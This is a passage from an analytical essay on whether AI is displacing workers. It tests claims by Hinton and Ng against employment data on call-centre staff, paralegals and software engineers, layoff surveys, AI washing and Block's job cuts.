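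The occupation can shrink with very few layoffs. Customer service has high turnover, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 289,500 openings a year, all of them to replace people who leave. Employers would reach the projected decline by not replacing about one in twenty of those people. The loss of 130,180 jobs in one year could also have happened without any layoffs. Because the people who lose out in this kind of decline are those who were never hired, surveys of laid-off workers would miss it, and payroll data on young workers would be more likely to show it.

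### The Philippines and India

American job figures don't show whether a lost job was automated or moved overseas. The Philippines is one of the world's largest suppliers of call-centre work, and most of the agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked there. Its outsourcing industry association, IBPAP, counted about 1.82 million jobs in 2024 and expected 1.9 million in 2025. These totals include back-office and software work, but call centres are the biggest part. An industry close to collapse would not expect to add 80,000 jobs, and some of those jobs may well have moved from the United States.

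Hiring looks weaker in India. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the country's business-process industry, which employs about 1.65 million people in call centres, payroll and data handling, had added fewer than 17,000 workers in each of the previous two years. A few years earlier it had been adding more than 100,000 a year. These figures, from the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, show that hiring has almost stopped, but most people already in the industry have kept their jobs. Early automation could produce this pattern, but so could a fall in orders from abroad.

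Displaced workers in these countries also have different options from those in the United States. A call-centre job in Manila pays well by local standards, so an agent who loses one could face a proportionally larger pay cut in their next job than an American agent who earns less than the national median.

### Can displaced workers retrain?

Economists have evaluated retraining for decades, with mixed results. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz, Burkander and colleagues, 2017) followed jobseekers in 28 areas of the United States who had been randomly assigned different levels of help from the main federal employment programme. After 30 months, people who could apply for training money were earning no more than people limited to counselling and job-search help. Any benefit from the money is hard to detect, because many people without it found training elsewhere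 and because people earn less while they study.

Hyman (2018) covered a longer period in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme that pays for training and extended benefits for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approved cases more readily than others, and chance largely decided which official got which case, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not get in. Those who got in earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but the annual gain shrank and had almost disappeared by the tenth year.

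The best results come from programmes that train people for particular jobs in one industry, often with employers' help. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg, 2022) re-examines four randomised evaluations of such programmes, whose trainees mostly had no college degree. Earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. But the programmes screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, so people who would fail the screening may not gain as much.

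So people with little formal education can retrain if the programme is good and employers in the new occupation are hiring. But all of this evidence predates the present wave of AI, and Hinton argues that there won't be an occupation to move into. The official projections partly support his view for the jobs most like customer service. The table shows Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for customer service and for five occupations that the Bureau lists as similar or that belong to groups it lists as similar.

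| Occupation | US jobs, 2025 | Projected change to 2035 | Median pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | −5.3% | $44,770 |
| Bank tellers | 339,200 | −13.2% | $43,030 |
| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | −6.0% | $45,010 |
| Computer user support specialists | 750,600 | −3.5% | $61,860 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 947,500 | −1.7% | $38,010 |
| Retail salespersons | 3,998,100 | −0.3% | $35,410 |

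A few related jobs, such as computer network support, are still growing slightly. The entry for computer user support is the most worrying for retraining, because Per Scholas, one of the most successful programmes that Katz and his co-authors examined, trains people for that kind of work.

Jobs that involve looking after people in person are harder to automate, because AI that can talk still can't take a patient's blood pressure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 107,600 more medical assistants by 2035, a rise of 12.9%, and they typically need a certificate rather than a degree. Hinton himself suggested plumbing as a good career on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025, because machines would take a long time to match people at physical work. His statement at Ai4 that AI will be able to do "any job" these workers could retrain for is therefore too strong, at least until robots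 are much better. It would be easier to defend if he limited it to desk jobs.

Whether retraining is worthwhile also depends on when AI takes the new job. In Hyman's study, nearly all the benefit of the programme came within ten years, so a call-centre worker who retrains at 40 for a job that AI takes when they are 50 may still have been right to retrain. Hinton gave no date for this part of his argument. Fore (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, quotes him comparing prediction to driving in fog, with a clear view of the next year or two and none of the world in ten years. In the same conversation, he said he did not expect AI to create nearly as many jobs as it eliminates.

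### Paralegals

Paralegals help lawyers by researching the law, organising files and drafting documents. Hinton used them as an example of jobs already being lost to AI. Buntz quotes him as saying that paralegal work is "more or less disappearing" because AI does it better than people.

American employment figures don't support this. When he spoke, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* estimated 376,200 jobs in 2024 and projected 376,800 in 2034. Three weeks later the Bureau replaced those figures with an estimate of 404,900 jobs in 2025 and a projection of 403,800 in 2035. Both projections are flat, but as already described, they assume normal technical progress. The estimates for 2024 and 2025 don't depend on that assumption, and they show no sign of the occupation disappearing.

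A separate household survey is less encouraging. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 388,000 full-time paralegals in 2022, 371,000 in 2023, 380,000 in 2024 and 378,000 in 2025. The fall over three years is under 3%, which could be noise in a survey of this kind. More recent figures cover only the legal sector as a whole, including lawyers and judges. It had a record 1,237,200 jobs in May 2026, according to a Reuters report quoted by TaxProf Blog (2026). Reuters took this to mean that legal AI had not yet affected staffing, but the number of paralegals could be falling even as the total rises.

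Hinton's statement is more defensible if he meant paralegals' work rather than their jobs. AI can now do much of the research and drafting, but paralegals also interview witnesses, obtain sworn statements and help lawyers at trials, and they may be spending more time on those tasks. Griffin told the legal newspaper Daily Journal that AI was assisting paralegals, many of whom were already overworked. Griffin also saw firms combining the jobs of legal secretary and paralegal, partly because they can bill clients for a paralegal's time. A firm that charges by the hour loses income when the work takes fewer hours, which gives it a reason to automate slowly. But clients may eventually refuse to pay for hours that AI makes unnecessary.

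Official projections have moved closer to Hinton's view. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) had paralegal jobs growing by 1.2% in the decade to 2033. The projection to 2034 was 0.2% growth, and the one to 2035 is a 0.3% fall. Hinton may be right that paralegal employment will fall, but in August 2026 he described most of that fall as having already happened.

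### Hinton's prediction for 2026

In December 2025, CNN asked Hinton what to expect in the coming year. He said AI would have "the capabilities to replace many, many jobs" (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*). He was forecasting what AI would be able to do, so continued high employment doesn't prove him wrong.

AI has improved as he expected. He told CNN that the length of the tasks it can complete was doubling about every seven months, which means a little over tripling in a year. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is harder to judge whether AI can replace "many, many jobs", because there is no agreed test for that. The official exposure ratings put 206 of 831 occupations in the top category, but they can't show what changed in 2026, because they rank occupations against each other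 and their theoretical part is based on AI no better than what existed in mid-2023.

The figures so far don't show replacement on that scale. The legal sector was still growing in May 2026, and the latest detailed count of customer service jobs is from May 2025, before Hinton made the prediction. The next count, for May 2026, will probably not come out until 2027.

Hinton told CNN in December that AI could already replace call-centre staff. At Ai4 in August he seemed more cautious, saying it might not yet do the job better than they do. Both statements can be true, because a company can replace its staff with something worse if it is cheap enough. Klarna did so, by its chief executive's own account, and went back to hiring people when customers got worse service, though it kept most of the automation. Call-centre workers are therefore at risk well before AI is better at the job, and how soon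 depends a good deal on how much bad service customers will put up with.

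## Software engineers: the jobs Ng says are growing

Software engineering is a test of whether AI destroys jobs wherever it becomes good at the work, because writing code is one of the things AI does best. Ng says software engineers aren't losing their jobs. Job postings and official employment figures mostly support him, though the growth is weaker than he suggests, and payroll records show that the youngest engineers haven't shared in it.

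### Ng's letter of May 2026

Ng had argued the point at greater length three months before Ai4 in *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, a letter in his company's newsletter. He calls overblown stories of mass unemployment "irresponsible and damaging". AI tools affect software engineering more than any other sector, he writes, yet companies are still hiring plenty of engineers. He takes this as a strong sign that AI, like earlier technologies, creates far more jobs than it destroys, and adds that US unemployment was only 4.3%.

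Software may be a poor guide to other work, though. Companies can find new uses for cheaper software much more easily than for cheaper customer support. If demand for software is elastic and demand for customer support isn't, the same AI could add jobs in software and remove them in support. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that demand for software has so far been elastic enough that when better tools made software cheaper and better, customers bought so much more of it that the number of developers rose. But a person had to operate nearly all of those tools, which is less true of coding agents.

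Much of Ng's letter is about why people believe in a "jobpocalypse". He says business software often costs $100 to $1,000 a year per user, but an AI company can make a price of $10,000 seem reasonable by persuading customers that its product replaces an employee who earns $100,000. He also thinks employers blame AI for layoffs to avoid admitting that they hired too many people during the pandemic. He compares the fear of mass unemployment to earlier scares about nuclear power, overpopulation and dietary fat, which he says led to bad policy.

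These may be good reasons to distrust what AI companies say about their products, but they are weak evidence about employment, because a product that really replaced a $100,000 employee would also sell for $10,000.

Ng ends by forecasting an "AI jobapalooza". He expects many more jobs in AI engineering, a lot of them outside the companies that have traditionally employed developers, and he is optimistic about the job market as a whole. He gives no numbers or dates, so the forecast will be hard to check. The newsletter issue that carried his letter, The Batch's *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026), also included a less confident article on AI at work, which described the current signals as conflicting and left open whether AI would raise or lower employment overall.

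Ng said at Ai4 that AI broadens jobs, for engineers as well as marketing coordinators. This helps explain why employers might want more engineers even as AI writes more of the code, since each engineer can now deliver more. It also suggests that employers would want experienced engineers, because someone who oversees a whole system needs to know how whole systems go wrong, and people mostly learn that on the job.

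### Job postings and official employment

Ng is right that software job postings are up. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Software's share of postings also rose in most of the large economies it studied, but not in France or Germany.

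In Indeed Hiring Lab's June 2026 figures, software job postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level of February 2020, while postings across the whole economy were about 1% above theirs.

The size of the rise in software postings depends heavily on the starting date. Indeed Hiring Lab counts from 24 February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, and postings were close to their lowest. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* shows the same index at 66.0 on 7 February. From that day to June 2026, the index rose only about 10%. Most of that rise is recent, as the index was just 67.4 in early December 2025 and 72.1 on 1 May 2026. Claude Code had been available for nine months before postings rose much above their early February 2025 level, so the launch date alone is weak evidence that coding agents caused the recovery.

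Ng named no baseline. February 2020 is the fairest one for judging the level of demand, because it comes before both the hiring boom and the cutback that followed. On that baseline, demand for engineers is recovering but still weak. Starting from 2022 would show a much bigger fall, but that year was exceptional. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* says that no other industry hired so frantically then or cut back so hard in 2024 and 2025.

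Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings in the year to May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, and many postings were in both groups. The senior share fits Ng's remark that employers can't find enough skilled engineers, and the AI share gives some early support to his forecast about AI engineering.

Official figures also show growth, but slower than before. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) used the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate to count people in occupations where programming is an important skill. These coders make up about 3.7% of American workers, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. To separate trouble for coders from trouble in the industries that employ them, Crane and Soto compared the actual number of coders with the number there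 would be if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry.

Crane and Soto found that coder employment was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Slower growth in the industries that employ coders did not explain the difference. They warn that the slowdown may overstate the harm to people with programming skills, who may have found work in other occupations. Their paper appeared in March 2026, too early to capture much of this year's rise in postings. They also expect any growth from elastic demand to take time, because businesses have to develop new products before they need people to work on them. The slowdown doesn't refute Ng, but "hiring remains strong" is a generous description of it.

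### The Stanford payroll study

Totals like these don't show who is getting the jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) breaks employment down by age and exposure to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, also led the study of support agents given an AI assistant.

The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million workers at American firms. The researchers followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any time. Payroll records count people who have jobs. Job postings are a less reliable guide to employment, partly because employers who use AI to write adverts may post jobs they have little intention of filling.

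Brynjolfsson and colleagues put workers into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over. They ranked occupations by exposure, using ratings that the AI model GPT-4 gave each occupation's tasks, and divided the ranking into fifths. Software developers and customer service representatives are both in the most exposed fifth.

Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of mass displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations, employment grew by about 10%.

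The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates these figures monthly, and its October 2026 dashboard shows the same split among software developers. The number aged 22 to 25 has fallen a lot and the next-youngest groups have shrunk slightly, while the older groups have grown. In customer service, the number of workers aged up to 30 has also fallen, while the number of older workers has grown.

Employers have mostly done this by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs are not leaving or losing them any faster than before. Their base pay hasn't fallen behind much, although the data exclude bonuses and shares, which are a large part of what many engineers earn.

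The gap has grown since the study first came out in August 2025, but its headline numbers aren't all comparable. The first version gave a fall of 13% and a later one 16%, both after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. The 2026 version uses the simpler comparison above. By that measure, the gap grew four percentage points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Comparing the original 13% with the latest 19% would wrongly suggest an increase of six points.

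### More engineers, fewer beginners

A made-up company shows how Ng and the Stanford researchers can both be right. It has 1,000 software developers, 100 of them aged 22 to 25, and nobody leaves. Every year 30 of the younger group turn 26, and the company normally advertises 40 jobs, 30 for new graduates and 10 for experienced engineers. This year it advertises and fills 10 jobs for graduates and 45 for experienced engineers.

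| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs advertised in the year | 40 | 55 | +38% |
| Developers aged 22–25 | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Older developers | 900 | 975 | +8% |
| All developers | 1,000 | 1,055 | +5.5% |

Postings and total employment are up, and the company has dismissed no one. Its chief executive could truthfully complain about a shortage of skilled engineers. But a graduate looking for a first job there has a third as many openings as last year's graduates had.

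Young workers are also such a small group that large changes in their employment can barely affect the totals. In the Stanford data, the exposed occupations accounted for 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022. An 11% fall in those occupations lowers the age group's employment by about 6%, but growth in other occupations offsets about 4 points of that, leaving a fall of roughly 2%. The age group made up only 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, so a 2% fall in its employment lowers the total by less than 0.17%.

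In a few years, when this year's small intake of graduates reaches 26, the company in the example will have fewer people it trained who are ready for experienced jobs. If its competitors hire in the same way, it will have to pay more for experienced people. The shortage Ng describes could therefore get worse because companies are training fewer beginners. That would be good for engineers who already have experience, at least while AI can't do the work without them.

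### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

None of this proves that AI caused the fall in hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing makes companies hire less. Iscenko and Millet (2026) proposed the rate rises as a rival explanation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after the rate rises began but before ChatGPT came out.

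In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes their result. But the adjustment uses pre-2020 estimates that mainly capture how rate rises affect goods-producing industries, so it could miss much of what happened to software companies in 2022. The gap for young workers kept growing as rates levelled off and then fell, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

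Companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, especially in tech, and some of the fall could be a correction. When the Stanford researchers remove tech firms or computer occupations from the data, "you still get this effect," Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026). That answers the objection for young workers in general, but not for software engineers, because the test leaves many of them out. In their reply on interest rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the steep fall in employment among young developers has several causes.

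The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to AI. The gap started to open soon after late 2022, when AI models could do little useful office work. The researchers also compared more and less exposed young workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole firm. In that comparison, the fall became statistically significant only in 2024. The researchers accept that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier decline. In the 2026 version of the study, the within-firm estimates also depended more on how they prepared the data.

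A longer run of data helps separate the pandemic correction from what came later. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by about November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. A correction can't easily explain the other 17, because it should have stopped near the old level.

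Adjusting for education weakens the result most. The table shows how much worse young workers did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, depending on what Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
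| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

The 9-point gap is only weakly significant, and the 8-point gap could be due to chance. How much this matters depends on why graduates are struggling. If school closures left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment rightly removes a cause unrelated to AI. But AI is particularly good at the written, teachable knowledge people get from a degree. If employers need fewer graduates for that reason, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The researchers treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as the ends of a range. The pattern also appears in occupations where few people have degrees, which counts against a purely educational explanation.

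ADP's clients don't represent the whole economy either. Up to 2024, the American Community Survey, a much larger official survey, shows a gap of only about 2 points, which could easily be chance, while the payroll data show 13 points. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. The discrepancy comes mainly from education, health and public administration. So the 19% is probably too high for young Americans as a whole, but the evidence is firmer for the kinds of company that employ most software engineers.

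The best evidence that AI is responsible for some of the fall comes from data on how people use it. The researchers used records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to distinguish occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI from those where they work through tasks with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group. It didn't fall in the same way in the second, where employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. High interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. Employment of the most exposed young workers also fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. But the falls were large across the West, where much of the tech industry is, so AI use may not be the reason.

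AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners, though the evidence is better for the period since 2024 than for the first year after ChatGPT. Nobody yet knows how much of the 19% AI explains. Its share is especially uncertain for young software developers, because the pandemic boom and the rise in interest rates also affected their industry.

### How long will people know more than AI?

Ng is optimistic because he believes people have a "context advantage" over AI, which he expects to last for many decades. Buntz reports that he told the audience, "You know more than the AI does," and called this an important message for young people. Software is a good test of this claim because AI already writes so much of the code.

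AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Human developers review this code. Google also said that AI agents and developers together had finished a complicated code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

Agents can often finish a day's programming task, but people are still closely involved. In October 2026 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code at the time, but an engineer can still decide what a change should do and step in when the agent gets it wrong. If even a leading AI laboratory needs people for most of its code changes, Ng is right about the present.

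The 88% is less useful for predicting employment. It counts changes, not hours, so a change that took an engineer two days in 2023 and one that took ten minutes of instructions in 2026 both count as needing a human. Engineers could stay involved in almost every change while each handled many times more of them. Whether companies then employed more or fewer engineers would depend on how much more software people wanted. A figure from a single month also can't show how quickly the need for people is falling.

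Benoit Schillings of Google DeepMind agrees with Ng about where people are still ahead. In his conference talk *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (2026), he argued that generating code has become fairly easy for AI, while designing software, understanding large codebases and planning remain hard. People still have "a very clear edge" at looking at a system in a wider context, he says in the Conffab transcript. But he expects people to keep the job of designing software "at least in the near future", which is a much more cautious forecast than one of many decades. He also described ways to train better coding models by letting them practise against themselves, as game-playing programs do.

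AI might also speed up its own improvement. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November 2026 that AI systems helping to build their successors were a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The October report had found no significant speed-up of this kind, so the evidence from within the laboratory is mixed. Still, Ng's forecast holds only if AI stays well behind people on context for much longer than today's coding models have existed.

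AI can already draw on the context in a company's records. People learn the rest from practice, such as which customer always changes their mind or why the last attempt to replace the billing system failed. The Stanford study has some evidence that this practical knowledge protects workers. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that depend more on experience, even after adjusting for education. Among the youngest workers, employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend more on knowledge from books, but this result disappeared after the same adjustment.

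This supports Ng's claim for an engineer with twenty years at one company, but a 22-year-old has had little time to build that kind of context. Ng's argument is therefore weakest for the young people he wants to encourage. They would normally get that experience in a first job, and companies are offering fewer entry-level jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI.

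## Layoffs blamed on AI

Ng argued that people exaggerate AI's part in layoffs, citing the chief executive's survey, in which AI had replaced only 1.4% of those laid off. But American employers blamed AI for 21% of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026. Both figures could be right, because they are shares of very different totals.

### Where the 1.4% comes from

In the Vegas PBS clip, Ng describes his source as the head of a large workforce company. This is very probably Denis Machuel, chief executive of the Adecco Group, the world's largest staffing company. Machuel told Ng on *Is the Jobpocalypse Real?*, a Bain podcast episode that Ng co-hosted, that Adecco asks laid-off people why they lost their jobs. He said that a few months earlier, only 1.4% of those in layoff plans had said AI replaced them.

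Neither man gave the sample size, the countries or the exact question. Adecco's data come from its career-transition business, which helps laid-off people find new work, usually at their old employer's expense. Small firms seldom pay for this help, so the survey probably included few of their former staff. Machuel was describing what workers had told Adecco, but when Ng repeated the figure, he presented it as the share of them that AI had "actually" replaced.

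The same business, Adecco's career-transition arm LHH, had earlier published a figure nine times as large. LHH (2025) studied 8,281 of its clients between January 2024 and March 2025 and found that 12.4% cited AI as a factor in their layoffs. AI can be a factor without replacing anyone directly, for example if a company merges two teams because software has halved their paperwork. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, since AI was improving and its role in layoffs is unlikely to have shrunk to a ninth of what it was.

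Adecco has a commercial interest in both messages. The Next Web's *Adecco’s CEO says AI is changing jobs, not destroying them* notes that Adecco sells human labour, which gives Machuel a reason to play down job losses. LHH sells help with changing careers, so it has a reason to stress disruption.

### Asking people why they lost their jobs

The polling company Gallup got a similar result to Ng's and published more about its method. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, by James and Pendell, describes an early 2026 survey that asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to give the primary reason for it in their own words. Only 1% named AI or automation. According to Buntz, 15% named restructuring, 11% budget cuts, and 11% economic conditions.

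The survey covered more than 23,000 workers, but only 660 were in the laid-off group, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026). One per cent of 660 is about seven people, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, and Gallup's 1% is effectively the same as Ng's 1.4%.

Gallup didn't suggest AI as an answer, which is an advantage. But it asked for one main reason, and workers can only name causes they know about. James and Pendell accept that some who answered "restructuring" may have lost their jobs partly because of AI without being told.

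Questions that mention AI get very different answers. *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey in which most of those who suspected AI had never been told by their employer that it was a factor. Some of them will have guessed correctly, but people who lose office jobs in 2026 have read enough about AI to suspect it either way.

| Survey | What laid-off people reported | Share |
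|---|---|---|
| James and Pendell (Gallup) | AI or automation was the primary reason | 1% |
| Adecco, as Machuel described it | AI replaced them | 1.4% |
| LHH | AI was a factor | 12.4% |
| O'Bannon | They believe AI played a role | 53% |

*ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed Americans, taken between 30 July and 4 August. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, another small percentage, but one that implies far more lost jobs than the previous figure. Another 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% said they had received an AI-related promotion. Dixon, a sociologist who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few had lost jobs.

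However, his 3% is a share of all roughly 160 million US workers, so it would mean that nearly 5 million people had lost a job to AI, more than twenty times the number of cuts that employers have attributed to it. The figure is probably inaccurate, because 3% of the sample is about 38 people, and a few careless answers in an online poll can change a number that small a lot. The poll also left out everyone who was still unemployed.

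AI may affect who loses a job even when it isn't the reason for the layoffs. Gallup estimated that tech workers who used AI less than once a month had an 18% chance of having been laid off, compared with 6% for those who used it more often. Managers may prefer to keep people who use AI, but AI users may also have had safer jobs to begin with.

### What employers announce

The usual source for employers' explanations is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, another firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts US-based employers announced and sorts them by the reason given. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total for November at 75,321, up 71% from October. The total for the year so far is 692,510, down 41% from the same point in 2025.

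Employers attributed 20,992 of November's job cuts, or 28%, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Market and economic conditions were the most common reason, at 33%. Employers have attributed 142,393 cuts to AI so far this year, 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

The monthly numbers vary too much to measure what AI can do. AI accounted for about 40% of announced cuts in May, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, which works out at roughly 39,000 jobs. By the end of July, the year's total for cuts attributed to AI was 112,713, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Subtracting that and November's figure from the latest total leaves fewer than 9,000 for August, September and October together.

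A few large announcements can produce swings like these. In November the consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790, more than any other state, so that one plan probably accounts for most of November's AI total. Many of the jobs will exist for years, and the company could remove some by not replacing people who leave.

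Announced cuts are also a small part of all layoffs. James and Pendell cite an official count of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. Challenger's firm has counted about 63,000 announced cuts a month this year, or roughly 3% of the March total. The cuts blamed on AI average about 13,000 a month, or 0.7%.

So employers' announcements and Gallup's survey don't really conflict. Employers can blame AI for a fifth of announced cuts even if it accounts for only about 1% of layoffs, because most employers never make an announcement that Challenger's firm would count. The comparison is rough, partly because official discharge figures include people fired for misconduct. Some employers who announce nothing may also be replacing staff with AI.

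### AI washing

AI washing means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes, such as earlier over-hiring. Machuel told Ng that investors like to hear that AI is behind a layoff and are less impressed by a company adjusting its workforce to fluctuations in business. Reuters' *'Jobs, jobs, jobs' the AI mantra in Davos* (2026) reports that two executives at the World Economic Forum expected companies to use AI as an excuse for layoffs they were planning anyway.

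Surveys of employers are as inconsistent as surveys of workers. Nearly half of the employers in LHH's report said AI had already reduced their headcount. But *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey in which more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment.

A company that blames layoffs on AI may also mean that it is cutting staff to fund its spending on AI. Revill's *AI will not trigger employment collapse, staffing company Adecco Group says* lists Microsoft, HSBC, Amazon and Standard Chartered among companies that are laying people off as they shift investment towards AI. If a company closes a marketing team to pay for computing power, AI is the real reason for the layoffs, even though it isn't doing the team's work.

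Other employers sincerely expect AI to do the work but are wrong. *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026) reports that employers are asking nearly 20% of the US workers they replaced with AI to come back. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank made the same mistake with their customer service staff.

Employers may sometimes understate AI's role too, because replacing people with machines is unpopular. According to the news-summary site Briefly, Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026, during a big push into AI, but said the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the whole explanation.

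Ng's 1.4%, Gallup's 1% and Challenger's totals also leave out people whom companies never hired. In the Stanford payroll study, young workers were losing out mainly by not being hired.

### Block's 4,000 jobs

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, made one of the year's clearest claims that AI had made staff unnecessary. In a shareholder letter on 26 February, Block (2026) announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company." According to Payments Dive, he argued that a much smaller team using Block's own tools could do more and do it better. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year.

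Over-hiring is an obvious alternative explanation. According to Buntz, Block had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 and more than 12,000 at its peak. Steady growth of 8% a year from 2019 would have given it about 6,000 by early 2026, almost exactly the number it kept. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had also been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and had cut jobs repeatedly, often tying the cuts to annual performance.

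Over-hiring explains the timing less well. Dorsey could have made a cut this deep in 2024 or 2025, when Block had smaller rounds of layoffs, but he made it after what his letter called a strong year. The most likely explanation is that Block had more people than it needed, and that Dorsey came to believe AI tools made it safe to remove many of them at once. It is impossible to tell from the announcement how many he would have removed without AI.

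Block's shares rose 24% in after-hours trading, according to PYMNTS's *Block Slashes Staff as Primary Banking Actives Jump 22% to 9.3M*, and Kurtenbach (2026) reported that they were still up more than 20% before the market opened the next morning. The rise doesn't show that investors believed the AI explanation, because cutting 4,000 salaries raises profits whatever the reason. But other chief executives will have noticed the rise, which makes Machuel's suspicion about their motives more plausible.

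Dorsey's prediction about other companies has until February 2027 to come true, and so far it looks wrong. Technology companies including Snap and Atlassian have since announced large cuts and cited AI, but announced cuts across the economy are well below last year's level, and Blumenfeld reports that hiring plans are up 36%. A better test of Dorsey's explanation will be whether Block can keep growing for several years with about 6,000 people, without rehiring or passing the work to contractors.

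### The whole American economy

So far, national statistics don't show AI putting people out of work on a large scale. If it were, they should show it, whatever employers and workers say about the cause. Unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). It had been 4.3% when Ng wrote his letter in May.

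But the same release showed that employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. The monthly figure has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so the true change could be a small gain or a larger loss. The official unemployment rate can also fall when people stop looking for work, because it no longer counts them. Dixon notes that the workforce was already shrinking in the summer.

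Job losses on the scale that employers report are too small to show in the unemployment rate. The American labour force is about 170 million people. If all 142,393 cuts blamed on AI this year had already happened, and none of those people had found another job, the unemployment rate would be less than 0.1 percentage points higher. A rise to 10%, the low end of Amodei's forecast, would take about 10 million more unemployed people.

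The Budget Lab at Yale University, a policy research centre, looks instead at how workers are distributed across occupations. If AI were replacing people in particular jobs, those jobs would make up a shrinking share of the total. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. It found that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI was in wide use at work. Occupations more exposed to AI showed no sign of doing worse.

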